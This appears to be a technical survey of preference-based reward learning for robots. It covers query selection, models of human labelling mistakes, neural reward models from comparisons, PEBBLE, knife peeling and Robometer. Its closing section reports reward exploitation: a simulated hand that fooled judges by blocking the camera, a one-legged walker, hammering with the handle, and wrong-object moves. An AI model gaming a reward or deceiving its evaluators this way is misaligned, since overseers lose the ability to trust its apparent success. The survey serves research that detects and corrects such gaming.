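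This method is called *volume removal*. Let p be the probability that the person picks trajectory A, averaged over all the hypotheses. If the person picks A, the update removes a share 1 − p of the distribution's volume, and if they pick B, it removes p. The program searches for the pair that makes the smaller of these two shares as large as possible, which happens when p is 1/2. If people never made mistakes, each such answer would halve the set of hypotheses, and ten answers would leave about a thousandth of it. In driving simulations, the method found the right weights faster than methods that chose queries at random or did not construct their own queries.

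### When the best question is the hardest

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that volume removal can rate a useless query as perfect. A pair of identical trajectories also gives a p of 1/2, even though the person's answer contains no information. In the paper's example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. To split the possibilities in half, it asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same. The person has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers the probability the robot assigns to the correct speed.

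Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the pair with the highest *information gain*:

I = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights w. A good query makes the first term high and the second low.

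Suppose the program has two equally likely hypotheses, that the person likes slow movements or that the person likes fast ones. With illustrative probabilities, the two criteria compare as follows:

| Pair of rollouts | Chance of picking the first if the person likes slow movements | Chance if the person likes fast ones | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
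| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 2 and 8 m/s | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal rates the three pairs equally, while information gain clearly favours the last.

Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulated tasks, and 12 tried them with a Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. To decide when to stop, the program subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one for the time an answer takes, and stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

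The method works only as well as its model of the person, which assumes that a choice is hard only when the two rollouts have similar utilities. Rollouts that differ in speed, height, path and grip may be hard to compare even if one is much better. Bıyık and colleagues tested a selection criterion that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, but only with simulated users.

Information gain can also waste questions. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that information gain tries to determine every weight, although many different weights lead to the same behaviour. In the speed and smoothness example, the weightings (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) both make the fast rollout the best available, so a question that separates them would not change what the robot does. Ellis and colleagues choose queries that distinguish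 only between rewards with different consequences. This worked better than information gain in their tests, which included an assistive robot. APRIL had a similar aim, since Akrour and colleagues treated an accurate utility function only as a means to a good policy.

### Asking in batches

The person has to wait while the computer chooses a good query. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured 79 to 189 seconds per query for volume removal in five simulated tasks. They reduced this to between 4 and 6 seconds by choosing ten queries at a time, though part of the saving came from selecting among 500,000 pairs generated in advance instead of constructing each pair anew.

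The ten most informative queries are often nearly identical. The best of their methods therefore starts with the 200 most informative pairs, finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left. Biyik (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, later used determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items.

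Batches need more answers in total, because the program cannot use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question. Ten people each answered 150 queries in the 2018 study. About 70 answers were enough for sensible steering in a driving simulator, and about 100 for a robot that tosses a ball into a basket.

### How much active queries save

A user study compared active and random queries by having people teach a Fetch robot a form of mini golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, according to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022). *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) reports that the learned reward predicted 74% of people's further choices after 15 active queries, compared with 62% after 15 random ones. People rated the resulting shots 6.9 with active queries and 5.1 with random ones. Both versions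 used a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can represent curved reward functions. Active queries did not make up for an unsuitable model in this study. When the reward was modelled as a simple weighted sum, they also reached 62%, and people rated those shots only 3.4.

The most detailed recent figures come from simulated users. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where the user has to try each setting before comparing it with the last. They counted the queries needed to predict preferences with 10% error:

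| Query method | Queries needed | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | – |
| Information gain | 563 | 41% |
| Lookahead | 413 | 57% |

The lookahead method estimates how much each trial would improve both the model of the user's preferences and the model of how the device affects the user. At two minutes per trial, it takes nearly 14 hours, about 18 fewer than random queries. Much of that time goes into very close comparisons, and about 50 queries were enough when the test pairs differed more clearly. The advantage of information gain disappeared as the number of outcomes that users might care about grew, and at the highest number tested, it needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select questions about regions where the model had little data and its predictions conflicted only by chance.

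Computing information gain is harder still when the reward model is a neural network, because the program needs many plausible versions of the network. Programs usually train several networks instead and choose the pair of behaviours on which the networks disagree most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty along a few directions in which the network's weights can vary. On simulated control benchmarks, this method matched or beat four other ways of estimating uncertainty and ran much faster. *CRED* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty in generating informative pairs for the program to choose from.

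Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider both which question to ask and how hard it is to answer. Their robot arm starts with human demonstrations, in which people often neglect some aspect of the task, such as how close a coffee mug passes to somebody. The software estimates which features they neglected, discards what it had inferred about those features, and then selects queries by information gain. In simulation, behaviour based on the learned reward scored 13% higher after five queries than with standard information gain, and 31% higher in the most favourable case. Standard information gain is itself an active method, so these figures do not measure the advantage over random queries.

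Merker and colleagues also had the robot name the feature it was uncertain about and ask people to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, this made the questions easier to answer, reduced the reported workload and improved the learned reward. The researchers had told the participants what to want and given the software the correct list of neglected features, so the test was easier than ordinary use. Some participants disliked having to judge one feature in isolation. In simulations where people had neglected only one feature, the focused questions helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others.

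## Programming by feedback: allowing for the person's mistakes

APRIL chose its queries as if the person's answers were always correct. In 2013, the French group tried the approach on a physical robot and judged the rollouts themselves, and even they made mistakes that misled the robot. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) proposed a framework that models these mistakes. They expected trouble mainly at the beginning and end of training. The first rollouts are all so poor that the person has little reason to prefer one, and the last are so good that the differences are small. In both cases, a person who sees no progress may answer less carefully, which makes the robot's next attempts worse.

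### Programs, behaviours and utility

Like the 2011 algorithm, the framework has a space of programs that the computer searches and a space of rollouts that the person sees. It describes each rollout with a list of numbers y, such as the share of time the robot spent in each state.

The person's hidden utility function is again a weighted sum of these numbers:

U(y) = ⟨w, y⟩

Doubling every weight would not change which rollout is better, so the software uses only lists of weights whose squares add up to 1. This gives the preference margin a definite scale, which the model of mistakes needs. The software initially assigns all such lists the same probability, then updates the probabilities after each answer.

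Suppose the person teaching the plate-carrying arm gives speed a weight of 0.6 and smoothness a weight of 0.8. A rollout that scores 0.5 for speed and 0.7 for smoothness has a utility of 0.86. One that scores 0.7 and 0.3 has a utility of 0.66, so the preference margin is 0.2.

A few answers can be enough to learn a weighted sum, but a weighted sum cannot express every preference. For example, if the person values speed only when the plate stays level, the description of the rollout needs another number that combines speed and levelness.

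### One new rollout for each answer

As in APRIL, the person compares each new rollout with their memory of the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues also considered showing two new rollouts each time. Showing only one halves what the person has to watch, and the computer has to search for one program instead of a pair.

The disadvantage is that the most informative pair may not include the remembered rollout. In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used a result about product recommendations to argue that the loss is small. If the answers are correct, pairing the rollout that has the highest expected utility with its best partner gives at least 75% of the value of the best possible pair. The remembered rollout usually has a high expected utility, but not always the highest, so this guarantee does not strictly apply. The 2014 paper left the question open.

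Relying on memory also has a drawback that is not included in the mathematics. If the person wrongly prefers the new rollout, they will compare the next one against it.

### A threshold for mistakes

The model of mistakes uses a threshold, δ. If the preference margin z is greater than δ, the person always picks the better rollout. For smaller margins, the probability of preferring the first rollout is

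P(first over second) = 1/2 + z/(2δ)

This is a coin toss when the margin is zero, and it rises in a straight line to certainty when the margin reaches δ.

The software doesn't know the threshold. It assumes that δ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, M, and averages the probability over all these values. The result is

P(first over second) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/|z|))

for margins up to M. Beyond M, the software treats the answer as certain to be correct.

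If M = 1 and the margin is 0.25, a quarter of the possible thresholds lie below the margin, and for these the person always chooses correctly. For the other three quarters, the probability of a correct choice falls from 1 to 0.625 as the threshold rises, and averages 0.73. The overall probability of a correct choice is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 0.80.

Most other methods use Gaussian or logistic noise. In the table below, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the logistic model multiplies the margin by 5.5, so that all three models give the same probability of a mistake at a margin of 0.25.

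| Preference margin | Uniform threshold, M = 1 | Gaussian noise | Logistic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.996 |

The three curves are similar for small margins. Akrour and colleagues chose theirs mainly for convenience. The software can average over the unknown threshold with a simple formula, whereas the other models need a value for the amount of noise. M is also easy to interpret because it has the same units as utility. If y lists shares of time that add up to 1, two rollouts can differ in utility by at most √2, or about 1.41. Setting M to 0.71 then means that the person never gets a comparison wrong when the margin is more than half that maximum.

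The models differ most when the margin is large. At a margin of 1, a person with logistic noise still makes a mistake about once in 250 answers, but under the threshold model such a mistake has zero probability. If the person makes one anyway, the software assigns a probability of zero to their true utility function, and no later answer can raise it. M therefore has to be large enough to cover the largest margin at which the person will make a mistake.

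Akrour and colleagues assume that a person has a new threshold for each answer, not a fixed one. With a fixed threshold, one unusually large mistake could prevent the software from identifying an otherwise consistent utility function. Using a new threshold each time may slow learning, but it works better if the person changes their mind or several people take turns.

As a result, the software does not learn how reliable a particular person is. M stays the same even after 50 consistent answers, because each answer has its own threshold, which gives no information about the next one. The software also cannot distinguish a person who makes random mistakes from one who consistently prefers behaviour that does not serve their goal. In the second case, it learns the wrong utility function.

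### Choosing rollouts as if the answers were correct

The software uses the model of mistakes when it learns from an answer. But when it chooses the next rollout by maximising the expected utility of selection, it assumes the person will answer correctly, which makes the search much easier.

Akrour and colleagues proved that this shortcut loses only a limited amount of value. If the person picks the worse of two rollouts, the loss is the margin between them, so the expected loss is the margin multiplied by the probability of a mistake. With M = 1, the expected loss is 0.033 at a margin of 0.1, 0.050 at 0.25 and 0.038 at 0.5. It peaks at 0.051, at a margin of 0.28. The expected loss stays small because the person often makes mistakes only when the margin is small and little value is lost. In general, the peak is about M/19.6. A pair of rollouts chosen by assuming that the person answers correctly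 therefore has a value within M/19.6 of the best pair, even when the person makes mistakes.

In the 2013 robot test, M was 0.5, which puts the limit at 0.025. This is small compared with the largest possible difference of 1.41, but late in training an improvement may be only a few hundredths. Like the guarantee for product recommendations, the proof assumes that both rollouts can be chosen freely.

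To find the new rollout, the software draws one list of weights from those still plausible and looks for the best program under those weights. It then averages the weights of all the utility functions under which this program's average behaviour beats the remembered rollout, and looks for the best program under the average. Repeating this step never lowers the expected utility of selection, and the search settles in fewer than ten rounds. Because it may settle on a program that is better only than similar ones, the software repeats the search from ten different draws and keeps the best result. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward, so standard methods can solve it.

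### Tests on four problems

Akrour and colleagues tested the framework on three simulated problems and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall:

| Task | Answers needed | Wilson and colleagues | Runs | Maximum length of a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 25 squares | about 30 | – | 21 | 300 steps |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | about 15 | 48 | 3,000 steps |
| Balancing a bicycle | 15 | about 20 | 21 | 30,000 steps |
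| Nao, 13 states | 10 | – | 5 | 10 steps |
| Nao, 20 states | 24 | – | 5 | 10 steps |

In the grid, the robot had to reach one corner and stay there. It could move in four directions or stay put, but half of its attempts to move failed. The Nao started in a fixed position and had to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, using three possible actions. The larger version was harder because even the shortest successful rollout took all ten steps, compared with five in the smaller version. A later talk, *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015), gave slightly higher figures for the Nao, 12 and 25 answers.

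The grid and Nao problems required roughly one answer per state. Akrour and colleagues attributed the slow progress on the grid to their description of a rollout. It recorded the time spent on each square but not which squares were adjacent, so the software could not infer from one promising square that its neighbours were promising too. In the cart problem, the description had only nine numbers, each measuring how close the pole stayed to a particular angle and speed, and two answers were enough.

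A formula supplied the answers on the grid, the cart and the bicycle. On the cart, for instance, it rated the longer rollout as better, with some random mistakes. Akrour and colleagues do not state in the paper whether a person or a formula judged the Nao, although on their conference poster they describe the test as training "in-situ".

The comparison with Wilson and colleagues is inexact because the two tests differed. In the cart problem, the 2014 software had to account for only the angle and speed of the pole, while Wilson and colleagues also required the cart to stay near the middle of its track. Their simulated expert compared two clips of at most 20 steps per query, so 15 queries covered no more than 600 steps. In the 2014 test, a single rollout could last 3,000 steps. The newer method needed fewer answers, but a person might have had to watch the robot for longer.

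The bicycle comparison is closer, since both groups used essentially the same simulator. But the 2014 method could set the steering force and the rider's position to any value in a range, while the earlier method chose from five fixed combinations. Wilson and colleagues also again used short clips, of 300 steps, that started close to a balanced position, while the 2014 rollouts lasted up to 30,000 steps. Akrour and colleagues attributed their advantage to learning a utility function over behaviour, which had about a fifth as many parameters as the policy that Wilson and colleagues learned directly. Neither difference in the number of answers measures how well the model of mistakes works, because the two methods differ in so many other ways.

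### Distrust leads to more mistakes

The grid test also examined what happens when the software's estimate of the person's reliability is wrong. The formula that emulated the person had a maximum threshold, M_E, which the software assumed to be M_A. A higher M_E means a less reliable person, and a higher M_A means the software allows for more mistakes. Both values could be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, but M_A was never lower than M_E, which left six combinations.

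The simulated person made more mistakes when the software was set to trust their answers less. With M_E at 0.25, the error rate was higher when M_A was 1 than when it was 0.25. Akrour and colleagues had expected the number of mistakes to depend on M_E alone, since M_A only affects how the software interprets the answers.

A robot that trusts the person less learns less from each answer. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely. The first rates the new rollout 0.25 higher than the old one, and the second rates it 0.25 lower. If the person prefers the new rollout and M_A is 1, the first function becomes about four times as likely as the second. If M_A is 0.25, the same answer rules out the second function.

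Sebag and colleagues explained that the distrustful robot stays unsure for longer, so it more often shows rollouts close in utility to the remembered one. These are harder to judge. With M_E at 0.25, the person makes no mistakes when the utilities differ by 0.3, but gets 12% of answers wrong when they differ by 0.1 and 36% when they differ by 0.02. The extra mistakes slow learning further, so the next rollouts are also hard to judge. A trusting robot improves sooner and shows rollouts that differ more clearly, so the person's error rate falls. Akrour and colleagues call this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage and stress the importance of a good start.

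The person's actual reliability still had the larger effect on how fast the robot learned overall. A robot that distrusted a reliable person (M_A = 1, M_E = 0.25) learned faster than one that correctly judged a person to be moderately unreliable (both values at 0.5). In the short run, however, Sebag and colleagues found that a robot did better when it trusted a mildly unreliable person than when it distrusted a more reliable one.

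These results come from a formula that simulates a person's answers on a single small grid. The formula does not include boredom or offense, so the extra mistakes come entirely from the choice of rollouts. The effect might be stronger in real people if they lose patience with a robot that keeps showing near-identical attempts, or weaker if they notice small differences that the model treats as hard to see.

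The tests also left out the opposite error, in which the robot trusts the person too much. The threshold model is especially vulnerable to this error because a single mistake at a margin above M_A rules out the true utility function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) later simulated this case with the logistic model, and its results support the concern that overestimating a person's reliability can harm learning. The 2014 finding is therefore a reason to estimate reliability accurately, but not to assume that people are always right. On their poster, Akrour and colleagues concluded that the computer should trust the person "to a limited extent".

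Driss and colleagues' results with neural networks also fit the link between similar rollouts and mistakes, since varied policies helped on the walking task only when the judge was unreliable about close pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a related problem for active queries. In one of its error patterns, mistakes become more likely as the model's predicted returns for two trajectories get closer, so they are concentrated where the model is least certain, which is where many active methods choose their queries.

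People may make many mistakes in practice. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time, and that a 10% error rate can significantly impair learning. Its software learns a joint description of all the preferred trajectories and rewards behaviour that resembles it, without modelling the person's reliability. Each wrong answer therefore has less influence than it would if the software had to fit every pair.

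### Mistakes on a physical robot

The 2013 tests provide the clearest evidence from human judges. In *Interactive Robot Education* and *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the group taught an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to approach a stationary robot with its lights on. The task was a simplified version of the docking that robots in a swarm would need to form a larger machine.

The software reduced each camera image to one of 16 states. Fifteen combined one of five distances to the lights with one of three directions, and the last meant no lights were in sight. A policy assigned one of five movements to each state. The robot ran a policy for 80 time steps. The judge then touched its front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse", and returned it to the start. Since the software already had a model of how the robot moved between states, nearly all the time went into showing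 the judge the rollouts.

After five answers, all five runs had produced a policy that reached the target. In one run, the judge's third answer mistakenly favored a rollout that spent much less time at the target, and the state with no lights in sight ended up with the highest weight. This misled the robot, but it recovered after one more answer. The task was forgiving, because the robot could reach the target without ever losing sight of the lights. The judges had also designed the method, so the test does not show how someone unfamiliar with it would do.

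The tests also showed that people sometimes need an option besides "better" and "worse". When two rollouts seemed equally bad, the judge could touch the side sensors to indicate that the new one was neither. The software recorded this as two opposite comparisons. Under the model of mistakes, these two comparisons are most likely to occur together when the margin is zero, so this answer favours utility functions that rate the two rollouts equally.

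An early version of the software did much worse in a simulated grid with 25 squares. Akrour and colleagues report that only 75% of the runs had reached the target after 60 answers from a formula. They identified two likely causes. First, the software represented the plausible utility functions with a fixed sample, and few functions in the sample still fitted the evidence after many answers. Second, the formula ranked rollouts higher if they reached the target early, whether or not the robot stayed there, so the robot kept exploring after it had found the target. *Interactive Robot Education* describes a version that drew new samples when necessary and used a formula that rewarded time spent at or near the target. The 2014 result of about 30 answers came from a grid with this kind of formula.

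### A new way of programming?

Akrour and colleagues presented the framework as a new programming paradigm, in which the computer programs itself using a few answers from a person. Their poster places it after formal specifications in the 1970s and learning from examples in the 1990s. In their talk, Sebag and colleagues said its appeal is that people don't need to debug if they can just say no.

Parts of this idea were older. A 1996 project mentioned in the same talk used people's judgements to optimise the taste of coffee, and Brochu and colleagues used comparisons to adjust computer graphics in 2007. The main additions in 2013 and 2014 were the model of mistakes, the limit on how much is lost by ignoring that model during the search, and the finding about distrust.

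The framework requires less of the person who gives the feedback, but an engineer has to do a lot of work before the feedback begins. On the grid and the Nao, somebody had to define the states, and the software needed 1,000 random movements to learn how actions led from one state to another. The cart problem needed 33,000. On the bicycle, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to produce a good controller from the learned utility function, so the researchers replaced it with an evolution strategy, which a user who could only answer "better" or "worse" could not have done.

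Each comparison also provides at most one bit of information, so 15 answers can distinguish between at most about 33,000 possibilities. This is far too few to determine the 210 weights of the bicycle's neural network, which came mostly from the search in the simulator. The answers helped select a behaviour from those the engineers' system could already produce. This is useful, especially for adapting a robot to a particular person, but it does not replace programming.

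Saying "no" to a long rollout also doesn't identify what was wrong with it. Akrour and colleagues proposed that the robot should eventually be able to ask, "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?" In the 2024 talk, Akrour suggested giving robots policies that people can read, such as a list of points for an arm to pass through, so that the user could change the faulty part directly.

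## Neural reward models trained on comparisons

The weighted sums used from 2011 to 2014 could express only preferences that the description of a rollout captured. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes the robot's sensor readings and action at one time step and outputs a reward for that step. The network learns its features from the comparisons, so nobody has to choose them. It can represent much more complicated preferences, but it has thousands of adjustable weights and needs more comparisons. Its output may also be meaningless for behaviour unlike anything the person has compared.

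### From clips to a policy

Training follows the usual loop, with the person comparing short segments, as in Wilson and colleagues' work. In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, each segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps. The program fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, scoring each segment as the sum of the rewards for its steps. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to increase the predicted reward, and the updated policy produces new segments to compare.

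The person judges a whole segment, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of segment A rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and those of segment B 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The totals are 1.2 and 0.7, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.62. If the person picks B, training lowers all three rewards in A and raises all three in B, because one answer doesn't show which step made the difference. The model can only learn that from other comparisons that include some of the same situations.

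Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability of a wrong answer in their model is therefore at least 5%, however large the margin, whereas in the threshold model of *Programming by Feedback* it is zero at large margins. They chose the queries on which three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

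People could compare short segments faster than whole rollouts. Using short segments, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group, which had used whole rollouts, but needed less than ten times as much human time. Single frames were too short, because people took a while to understand any situation.

### The simulated robots of 2017

These experiments showed that comparisons could train policies for robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. In eight simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, a person's answers were half as efficient to equally efficient compared with answers computed by a formula, except on the four-legged robot, where the person's answers worked better. This was apparently because the instructions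 asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. However, each task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers in two of the eight tasks.

Christiano and colleagues noted that the true rewards in these tasks were simple enough for a more basic model than a neural network to learn. A backflip was a better test because the benchmark had no reward formula for it. With 900 answers, which took the researchers less than an hour to give, a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that writing a reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

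### PEBBLE: reusing experience

Christiano and colleagues used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the robot's latest behaviour and then discard it. This wastes experience but works well when the reward keeps changing. *Off-policy* algorithms store past steps and reuse them many times, but the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

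They also changed how training starts, since clips of a random policy are hard to compare. PEBBLE begins with 10,000 time steps of exploration without any feedback, in which the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest stored state to s, so the reward is higher when the robot is far from anywhere it has been. The idea resembles the novelty bonus of 2011, but this one stops once the person begins to answer. Some of the systems that *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) used as benchmarks still start with this phase.

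On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward benchmark even with 2,100. Recalculating the stored rewards accounted for a large part of PEBBLE's gain on a four-legged robot, and the exploration phase added more. The number of answers varied widely between tasks:

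| Simulated task | Source of the answers | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, three robots | Formula | 400–1,400 |
| Opening a door or window, closing a drawer, pressing a button | Formula | 2,500–10,000 |
| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a target | Formula | 25,000–50,000 |
| Swinging a pole, doing a backflip | Researchers | 50 each |
| Waving a leg | Researchers | 200 |

The small numbers in the last two rows are encouraging, but the judges had also designed the method, and there was no true reward to measure the results against.

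### Why physical robots need something else

According to OpenAI, the 2017 backflip took less than an hour of human time, but the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. A simulator can generate that experience much faster than real time, but a physical arm cannot. Torne and colleagues consider the on-policy algorithms common in simulation too inefficient for real robots. The time people spend answering is also a problem. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, giving 25,000 answers to teach a robot to open a drawer would take 21 to 35 hours.

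Recent work on physical robots therefore usually starts with a policy that already works some of the time, often one learned from demonstrations. Researchers then improve it using only recorded data, or let the robot practise briefly with an off-policy algorithm. They may also use a reward model already trained on data from many robots.

### Peeling with a knife

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used recorded data to train a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Peeling requires careful control of force on a curved, slippery surface. A good peel is thin, long and even, and no simple formula measures that. A person steered the arm remotely through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, and a policy learned to imitate the strokes from camera images and force readings.

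One expert then graded the recordings. The grades are scores, a form of evaluative feedback, although Lin and colleagues call them preferences. The expert sorted short sections of each stroke into six classes of thickness and gave the whole stroke a mark from 0 to 9. For apples, thickness made up 85% of the reward and the overall mark 15%, but the overall mark did not count where the thickness was unacceptable. A reward model learned to predict this reward from the sensor readings and the action. On strokes it had not trained on, it put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's grades.

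To refine the policy, Lin and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a second, smaller network to add a correction to each action. This network also imitated the demonstrations, but gave each time step a weight of

w = exp(βr) / average of exp(βr)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the weights favour good steps. With β at 2, for example, a step with a reward of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The robot therefore learns mainly from the best moments of the demonstrations and does not practise by trial and error.

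A peel counted as a success if its overall mark was above 3. In five trials each, the refinement raised the number of successes from three to five on apples and from four to five on potatoes, but these differences could easily be chance. The average marks rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes, which is better evidence of improvement, at least for apples.

Both parts of the reward seem to have mattered. On apples, refinement succeeded in two of five trials with the thickness classes alone and in none with the overall marks alone. A standard offline reinforcement learning method using the same reward model failed every time on both foods. The study shows that a person's judgements can refine a delicate physical skill when the demonstrations already contain good examples. It does not test whether comparisons would work as well as scores, though Lin and colleagues suggest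 rewards based on rankings as a next step.

### Robometer: one reward model for many robots

Learned reward models have typically served a single robot setup, according to *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced a general-purpose alternative. A general model has to learn from very large collections of robot videos. A program can easily label progress in a successful demonstration by scoring the first frame near 0, the last frame 1, and the others at even steps in between. But if the arm lifts a plate, drops it and tries again, the right score for each frame is not obvious, so the training data for earlier general models left out most failed attempts.

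Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used comparisons to include them. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model learned to estimate progress in each frame, to detect success, and to say which of two videos better matched an instruction. A program constructed the comparisons in three ways:

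- It paired a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one at the same task.
- It paired a video of the requested task with a video of a different task.
- It paired part of a successful video with a version that ran partly backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

None of this required new human judgements. The model outputs its choice between two videos separately from its progress estimates, and the robot trains on the estimates. Unlike those in the 2017 pipeline, the comparisons therefore affect the robot's training indirectly, by improving the estimates through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

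Liang and colleagues measured how well the models ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship:

| Training | Simulated tasks | Real scenes not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

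Adding comparisons to successful videos alone produces a gain, which shows that the benefit does not come only from having more data.

Robometer then supplied the rewards for training a real robot arm. The arm started with π₀, a vision-language-action model (a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into motor actions). An off-policy algorithm left π₀ unchanged and learned to choose the random noise that π₀ uses to generate its movements. After at most 45 minutes of practice, success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 trials. A person had to reset the scene, but the reward model determined when an attempt had succeeded.

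That is far less robot time than the 2017 pipeline needed, but the reward model estimates only how much of the instruction the robot has completed. It does not capture whether a particular person would accept more clatter for a faster table setting, which the earlier methods were designed to learn.

### When the policy exploits the reward

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, and some of that behaviour scores well only because the prediction is wrong. In the best-known case from the 2017 project, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead it moved between the object and the camera, which made it look to the people comparing the clips as if it was grasping the object. DeepMind (2020) uses the case to show that inaccurate human feedback can mislead a reward model.

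More answers from the same viewpoint would have reinforced this mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth and reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures. A reward model that uses one camera has the same weakness. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a model that combines several camera views, because fine progress is hard to judge from a single view. After the model was adapted to a new task with one demonstration, it raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95% in 150 attempts on a real robot, which took about an hour. This shows that a multi-view reward can work well, but not how much the extra views contributed. Cameras also miss some failures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the effects become visible.

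In other cases a person would recognise the bad behaviour but has never been shown it. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the policy later reached situations that the reward model had not learned about. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked much better in both the games and the simulated robot tasks. This is the best-supported remedy, but a person must remain available to give the comparisons.

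Comparisons can also expose faults in a hand-written reward. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker could get the maximum score while using only one leg, and they used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both. Ni and colleagues describe a robot that drives in a nail with the handle of the hammer, which can happen when a program chooses between candidate rewards by task completion alone. They instead choose the reward that agrees most often with a set of comparisons. Their full system outperformed earlier ones on ten simulated and five real tasks, though it also included other changes.

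Some exploitation is hard to notice because the robot is improving at the same time. *CriticHack* (2026) examines policies that learn from camera-based rewards and sometimes handle the wrong object. The training method penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy for this objective, the frequency of each outcome is proportional to its original frequency multiplied by an exponential of its reward. The table gives an illustration with made-up numbers, using exp(2r) as the multiplier:

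| Outcome | Reward r | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right object | 1.0 | 40% | 64% |
| Moves the wrong object | 0.9 | 20% | 26% |
| Moves nothing | 0.1 | 40% | 10% |

The robot succeeds more often, but it also moves the wrong object more often, because the reward model scores this failure much higher than the one it replaces. The two usual checks miss the problem, since the success rate rises and the reward model ranks every success above every failure. This pattern appeared with two reward models in simulation and again on a physical robot. Counting each type of failure separately would reveal it.

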